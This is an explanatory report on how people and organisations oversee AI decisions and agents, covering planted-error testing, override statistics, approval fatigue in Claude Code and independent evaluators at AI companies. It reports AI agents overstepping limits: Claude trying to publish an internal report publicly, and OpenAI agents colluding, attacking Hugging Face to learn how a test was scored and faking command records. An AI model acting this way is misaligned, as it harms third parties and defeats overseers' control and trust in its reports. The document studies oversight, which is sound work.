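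In a staged release, a new model makes real decisions about a few people first, then about more if the results are good. Ghanem recommends this for software repairs, with an automatic return to the old version if something goes wrong. If a new model handling 10,000 cases a day were wrong 10% of the time, it would make 1,000 wrong decisions a day. Releasing it to 1% of cases first would limit that to ten.

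A small release also takes longer to reveal some faults. At 100 decisions a day, reviewers need three days to see the 299 cases required in the earlier sampling example. Seeing 299 cases from a group that makes up 1% of applicants would take 299 days. The organisation can shorten this by including more people from small groups in the first stage, but those groups then bear more of the risk.

### Planting threats in airport baggage

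Planting known errors among the cases reviewers check is the most direct way to measure what share they catch, and airports have long used a version of this. Software projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag. After the screener judges the bag, the software shows whether they caught the threat. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who miss too many of these images must take further training and pass a test before they return to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught an average of 88% of the images.

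They also asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. About 34% showed either a visible flaw, such as one object seeming to pass through another, or a scenario no attacker would choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8% for threats projected onto bags and 65% for threats among loose items in a tray. If screeners had found all the unrealistic threats, their hit rate on the others would have been about 82%. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system still serves its purpose, but a screener who learned to look for flaws in the projection could score well and miss a real gun.

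Planted threats may also change how people search, because they make threats seem more common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a simulated baggage task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a threat fell from 50% to 1%. This fits the earlier prediction that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, although these people were searching images, not checking an AI. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that of seven remedies in one series of experiments, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, though false alarms also rose.

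Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets were a better use of labour than a second reader. In one arrangement, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images that all contained a target. The extra images raised the share with a target from 4% to 44%. When the targets looked roughly like tumours, people found more of them but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling targets from harmless shapes, and they advised against a clinical trial. Each experiment had only 34 participants, who were young adults rather than radiologists.

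Feedback can make reviewers more or less willing to report a fault. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments in which people who received feedback on every case learned how rare the targets were and became less willing to report them. Feedback given only during bursts of frequent targets made people more willing to report them. An organisation should therefore be careful about sending reviewers a long series of messages that their approvals were correct. Often it couldn't send them, because it doesn't know the right answers. *When experience does not promote expertise* notes that identity checks wouldn't need a human screener if the right answer were already known. Planted errors are an exception, since whoever planted them knows the answer.

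### Planting errors among AI decisions

To use this method on AI decisions, someone could take a real file, change the AI's answer to a wrong one and place the case in the queue. The organisation has to make sure that a planted decision never takes effect, even if the reviewer approves it. If each of 119 reviewers got one planted error a day, they would produce in one day more than the 93 results needed to estimate their overall catch rate to within about ten percentage points. Estimating one reviewer's catch rate that precisely would take 93 working days. Together, the reviewers would spend about ten hours a day on planted cases.

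Planted errors may be easier to spot than the AI's own. Ghanem proposes a ratio that can test for this:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{miss rate on the AI's own errors}}{\text{miss rate on errors planted independently of the AI}}$$

If reviewers miss 24% of the AI's own errors and 12% of planted ones, the ratio of the two miss rates is 2. The reviewers catch 76% of real errors, although the planted errors alone would suggest 88%. A ratio above 1 can mean that the same cases are hard for both reviewers and the AI, or that the planted errors were too obvious. To measure how many of the AI's own errors reviewers miss, the organisation still has to re-examine some real decisions carefully. It can then plant errors that resemble the ones reviewers missed.

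*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws to test how well AI companies catch problems in work done by their own AI systems, including problems that automatic monitors miss. It says nobody has yet run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

### Why an override rate means little

Many organisations know how often reviewers override the AI but not how often the AI is wrong. The two are related by

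$$\text{override rate} = \text{catch rate} \times e + \text{false-alarm rate} \times (1 - e)$$

where $e$ is the AI's error rate. Very different reviews can produce the same override rate. In each row below, reviewers override 500 of 10,000 decisions, or 5%, and every override reverses the AI's answer:

| What is happening | AI errors | Errors caught | False alarms | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
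| Perfect review | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Objections at random | 500 | 25 | 475 | 950 |
| Cautious review of a poor AI | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Eager review of a good AI | 100 | 60 | 440 | 480 |

A manager who sees only the 5% can't tell these apart. *Just AI Governance* therefore recommends reading correction rates alongside the reasons for rejection and the time reviewers spent, and examining individual cases closely.

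Once the organisation has estimated the error rate from a random sample, it can divide the override rate by the error rate to get the highest possible catch rate. If the AI is wrong in 4% of cases and reviewers override 1%, they catch at most a quarter of its errors. Ghanem adds that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't reviewing. Judging a single reviewer this way requires enough cases, since someone who has seen 20 decisions may not have met an error yet.

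### When intervention adds harm

Most of these measures encourage reviewers to object more, and people overrule good decisions too. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that human oversight can introduce errors and biases of its own. If every objection reverses the AI's decision, review reduces the number of wrong decisions only when

$$e > \frac{\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate} + \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

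Reviewers with a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% reduce total errors only if the AI is wrong in more than about 14% of cases. Below that, they would add more errors than they remove.

This argument is strong against letting one reviewer reverse decisions freely, but weaker against letting that reviewer pause them. At an airport, a screener's suspicion normally leads to a bag search, which delays the passenger by a few minutes. In the running example, reviewers pause about eight correct decisions for every wrong one they catch. Pausing is worthwhile if a wrong decision does more than eight times as much harm as a pause, leaving aside the work of the second look.

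Greater vigilance can still delay too many correct decisions. Suppose training raises the catch rate from 60% to 80% but also raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 25%. The reviewers catch 40 more errors a day and pause 1,470 more correct decisions, or about 37 for each extra catch. A hospital might accept that many pauses to catch a dangerous drug dose. With benefit payments, a quarter of honest claimants could have to wait for their money.

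### Seven conditions and the evidence for them

Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective review, with an indicator for each. The article is about software security and reports no new experiment. The first two columns below summarise its list, and the third gives the relevant evidence.

| Condition | Indicator | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on planted errors when working without the AI | Simulated tie-breaks were more accurate with more skilled people |
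| Time | Typical review time against the time available, and length of the queue | Mostly argument |
| Information | Missing items in the records of decisions | Mixed, since correct answers helped people judge an AI but explanations often didn't |
| Judgement before seeing the AI's answer | Share of decisions with a judgement recorded first, and how often it differs from the AI's | Mixed, with no overall gain in the heart-sound study |
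| Vigilance | Catch rate on planted errors over time, and override rate against the AI's error rate | Experiments with frequent targets, though false alarms tend to rise |
| Organisational independence | Reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest | Argument |
| Authority to halt | Time to halt in drills | Argument, though a catch is useless without it |

Fifteen seconds is too little time to read a file, but giving reviewers more time doesn't guarantee that they will catch more faults. Chen and Howe cite research in which forcing people to search for longer did not reduce misses in a difficult task.

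Ghanem's list leaves out two of the practical conditions, which are that reviewers aren't penalized for disagreeing and that they have a way to get the faults they catch fixed. The case for both rests mainly on argument and on failures such as Meta's. Some experimental evidence supports telling reviewers how well they did individually, since people who shared a monitoring job loafed less when they expected such feedback.

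Ghanem also hypothesises that when volume is high, checking a sample of reversible decisions catches more errors than having people approve every one. Ghanem says this would fail if people who approve every decision kept up their catch rate as the volume rose. An organisation could cheaply test whether they do by randomly giving some reviewers 84 cases a day and others 42, with the same planted errors in both queues. If both groups caught the same share of those errors, halving the workload would not be worth about 149 more salaries.

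## Can groups of people review AI agents that act in many steps?

People can review a few of an AI agent's most consequential steps, but in the best available test they caught very little when they had to approve every step. An AI agent carries out a task by taking many actions in software or on the internet. The records of these actions are often too long to read, so reviewers may need another AI to choose what they see and can only partly check its choices.

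### When every step looks harmless

A refused loan is a single output that a reviewer can compare with the file, but an agent that handles a company's invoices might open 50 emails, change a supplier's bank details and then pay the supplier. If the new details came from a fraudster, reviewing the finished work would be too late to stop the payment, so people need to review the agent's work before it pays.

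Steps that are harmless individually can also be wrong in combination. Suppose a company requires a manager to approve payments above £10,000, and the agent pays a £12,000 bill in three instalments of £4,000. A reviewer who sees only one instalment has no reason to object.

Reviewers sometimes can't tell that an action is a problem unless they know what came before it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident inside the company in which Claude, its AI model, failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. People often publish things on that site, so a reviewer would have had to know that this report was internal. An automatic check blocked the attempt.

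Long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If one step in 1,000 contains a serious error, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a 200-step task is

$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$$

### The case that oversight weakens the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. A person using an agent must judge each step it proposes while doing their own work. The agent produces plans, actions and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, so the person starts approving by habit. They also get less practice at the underlying task and become worse at recognising mistakes. The more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails, which Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983.

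Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training may reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make later users less careful. They don't show that this has happened.

The paper is a position paper without new experiments, and the evidence it cites is uneven. One directly relevant finding is that experienced programmers who oversaw coding agents treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automatic tests. A study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model is much less relevant, because it concerns writing and doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. The paper also cites users' own accounts of how dull the work is.

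One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents act, whereas search engines only return results for a person to judge, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Another objection is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that a tired person may not read the logs and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. Their reply about adaptation is the weaker of the two, since researchers can measure how people behave after hundreds of sessions with an agent.

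### What people approve and interrupt

Most of the published measurements come from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent called Claude Code. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Most commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate isn't alarming by itself. Users may also reject a plan because they want something different, not because they found a fault. Still, the gap suggests that people think harder about a whole plan than about its individual steps.

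Anthropic also ran an experiment that measured how often people catch a dangerous command. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They blocked the command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

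This is far below the half to two thirds of errors that people caught in the earlier experiments on single decisions. Errors were much rarer here, as they are in real work, which may explain part of the difference. But the testers were not working on their own projects, and people with something to lose might be more careful.

Anthropic's automatic check, an AI classifier, blocked 89% of the same commands. The full overlap, part of which follows by subtraction from Anthropic's figures, looks like this:

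| | Person blocked it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| AI check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the AI check could stop a command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the AI check alone. People blocked 15% of the commands that the AI check also blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so human approval helped least with the commands where it was most needed.

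Anthropic published these results to justify making the automatic check the default. It gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is even weaker evidence, because an AI graded the sessions and people who choose different settings may also do different work.

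Experienced users let an agent run without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. According to Blockchain News, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another Anthropic study, found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. New users interrupt in about 5% of turns (single stretches of the agent's work), and experienced users in about 9%.

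The two trends are consistent, because someone who lets the agent run can't refuse a step beforehand and has to interrupt instead. The higher interruption rate is some evidence that people adapt, as the objection to Mitchell and colleagues predicts. It doesn't show that experienced users catch more faults, because they may interrupt to change their instructions, and the figures don't count faults that nobody interrupted.

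### Which steps need a person?

In the table's example, an agent completes a task in 200 steps. Four of them, such as a payment or a message to a customer, can't be undone, and one of those four is faulty. A person who has to approve every step spends 20 seconds on each, while a careful check of one step takes five minutes. The table assumes that people who have to approve every step do as well as Anthropic's testers, that a careful reviewer catches 60% of errors independently of other reviewers, and that an AI finds the faulty step 89% of the time.

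| Arrangement | Staff time per task | Chance of stopping the wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| One person approves all 200 steps | 67 minutes | 5% to 17% |
| Two people check the four irreversible steps, and either can stop one | 40 minutes | 84% |
| One person reads the records of 2% of finished tasks | 1.3 minutes on average | 0% |
| An AI picks three steps for one person to check before they run | 15 minutes | 53% |

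The second arrangement looks best, but the 84% depends on a correct list of irreversible steps. If the agent changes a supplier's bank details in step 60 and pays in step 180, the change won't be on the list because it is reversible. Two people who see only the payment may both approve it. They also need to see the steps that led to it, including the earlier instalments in the case of the £12,000 bill.

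To provide some of this context, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related actions at once. A second person can also check consequential actions. This works for changes that the agent can hold back until someone approves them, such as edits to a draft.

Reading a sample of finished records can reveal a recurring fault, though it's too late to prevent harm in those tasks. As with single decisions, reviewers need at least 299 random records to be fairly sure of seeing a fault that affects 1% of tasks. They should read the raw log of actions rather than rely on the agent's own summary, because agents sometimes conceal failures or invent results. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing the log with the summary.

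They also suggest planting errors among an agent's steps and, when a reviewer misses one, giving that person a break, other work or more training. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge staff performance.

An organisation can combine these arrangements by checking ordinary steps automatically, having two people check irreversible ones, and reviewing a random sample of records afterwards. Anthropic argues that its automatic check is safer than typical manual approval, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

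### Three investigators at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test in which they were supposed to work separately. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let outsiders examine what the agents had written and done. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

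They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

Many of the transcripts contained several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, which take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If every transcript had been only a million tokens long, one person would have needed 65,000 hours to read them all, or about 36 years of full-time work.

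The investigators could still reconstruct how the agents had found one another, divided up work and moved on to the attack. The attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Some agents took part even though they had recognised that it was outside their task. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why a model acts, but here the investigators could compare it with messages and actions. They also traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts, and estimated that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

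Other questions remained unanswered because the agreement with OpenAI covered only seven questions, including one that OpenAI had added. The agreement excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether similar incidents had occurred and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The records were also not fully reliable, because agents had faked the record of at least one command in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases.

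The first set of data was also narrower, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI provided the broader set only for the third visit. The investigators revised their report substantially each time they returned. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, their report would have relied much more on the transcripts OpenAI had selected.

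OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, though METR says the report mentions every important redaction. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also acknowledges considering, while drafting and negotiating redactions, whether a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms and wanted access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents.

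The investigation began on 29 July, 16 days after Hugging Face cut off the agents, so it came too late to stop this attack, though it could help prevent another. METR published the report on 26 August. A full investigation that also traced the causes in training could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

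### When an AI chooses what people read

Three people couldn't read the transcripts, so they had AI agents search them and pick out passages. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

Using an AI to select passages for review is circular. People need the selection because they can't read the whole record, but without reading it they can't tell what the AI left out. If the AI misunderstands or hides something, they may approve a misleading selection.

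METR found that the AI helpers made mistakes. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two datasets. A third described how an attacking agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, but didn't make clear that the disguise was deceptive. The helpers also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check properly.

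The investigators noticed no case of a helper lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed one. One of them wrote in a post archived by The Code that they had no strong reason to expect sabotage, but that overseeing AI systems would probably get harder.

The best defense of using AI help is that people would otherwise have read almost nothing. METR says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without it. People can also use an AI without trusting it, because they can open any passage it selects and check whether it supports the claim.

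That reply deals with the AI's false alarms better than its misses. To find misses, people again need to read a random sample. They can easily read 299 short messages, but 299 transcripts at 50 hours each would take almost 15,000 hours. A random sample is therefore of limited use for finding a rare fault that develops slowly over a long transcript. METR's tracing of 100 messages tested whether the data were complete, not whether the AI helpers had understood them. For another check, an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, selected the random sample.

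Organisations can plant known faults in old records and count how many the AI finds. They can also have a model from a different developer make its own selection. The second model should help only somewhat, since Li and Hai found that even models from different families often make the same mistakes.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators used to test mostly finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. These evaluators would see much more than ordinary reviewers of AI decisions do.

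In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in evaluators on these terms, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. The promises are voluntary. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said that in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

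On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people got company hardware, office space and internal tools. METR can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and model-building details. Other evaluators have fewer rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish.

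A right to publish doesn't guarantee that readers will see the evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This tells readers more than the IMA could about DWP's fraud model, but they still have to take much of the case on trust.

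*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of agreements that OpenAI signed with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The evaluators get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as unfinished models, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed.

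Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He seems to be right based on the quoted terms, since an employee's access would not normally depend on the scope of one assessment.

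An evaluator's independence depends on money and people as well as access. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

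Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators.

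Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Even with access and a right to publish, an evaluator who finds a dangerous fault halfway through training can tell the company, and perhaps the public, but can't halt the run without the company.
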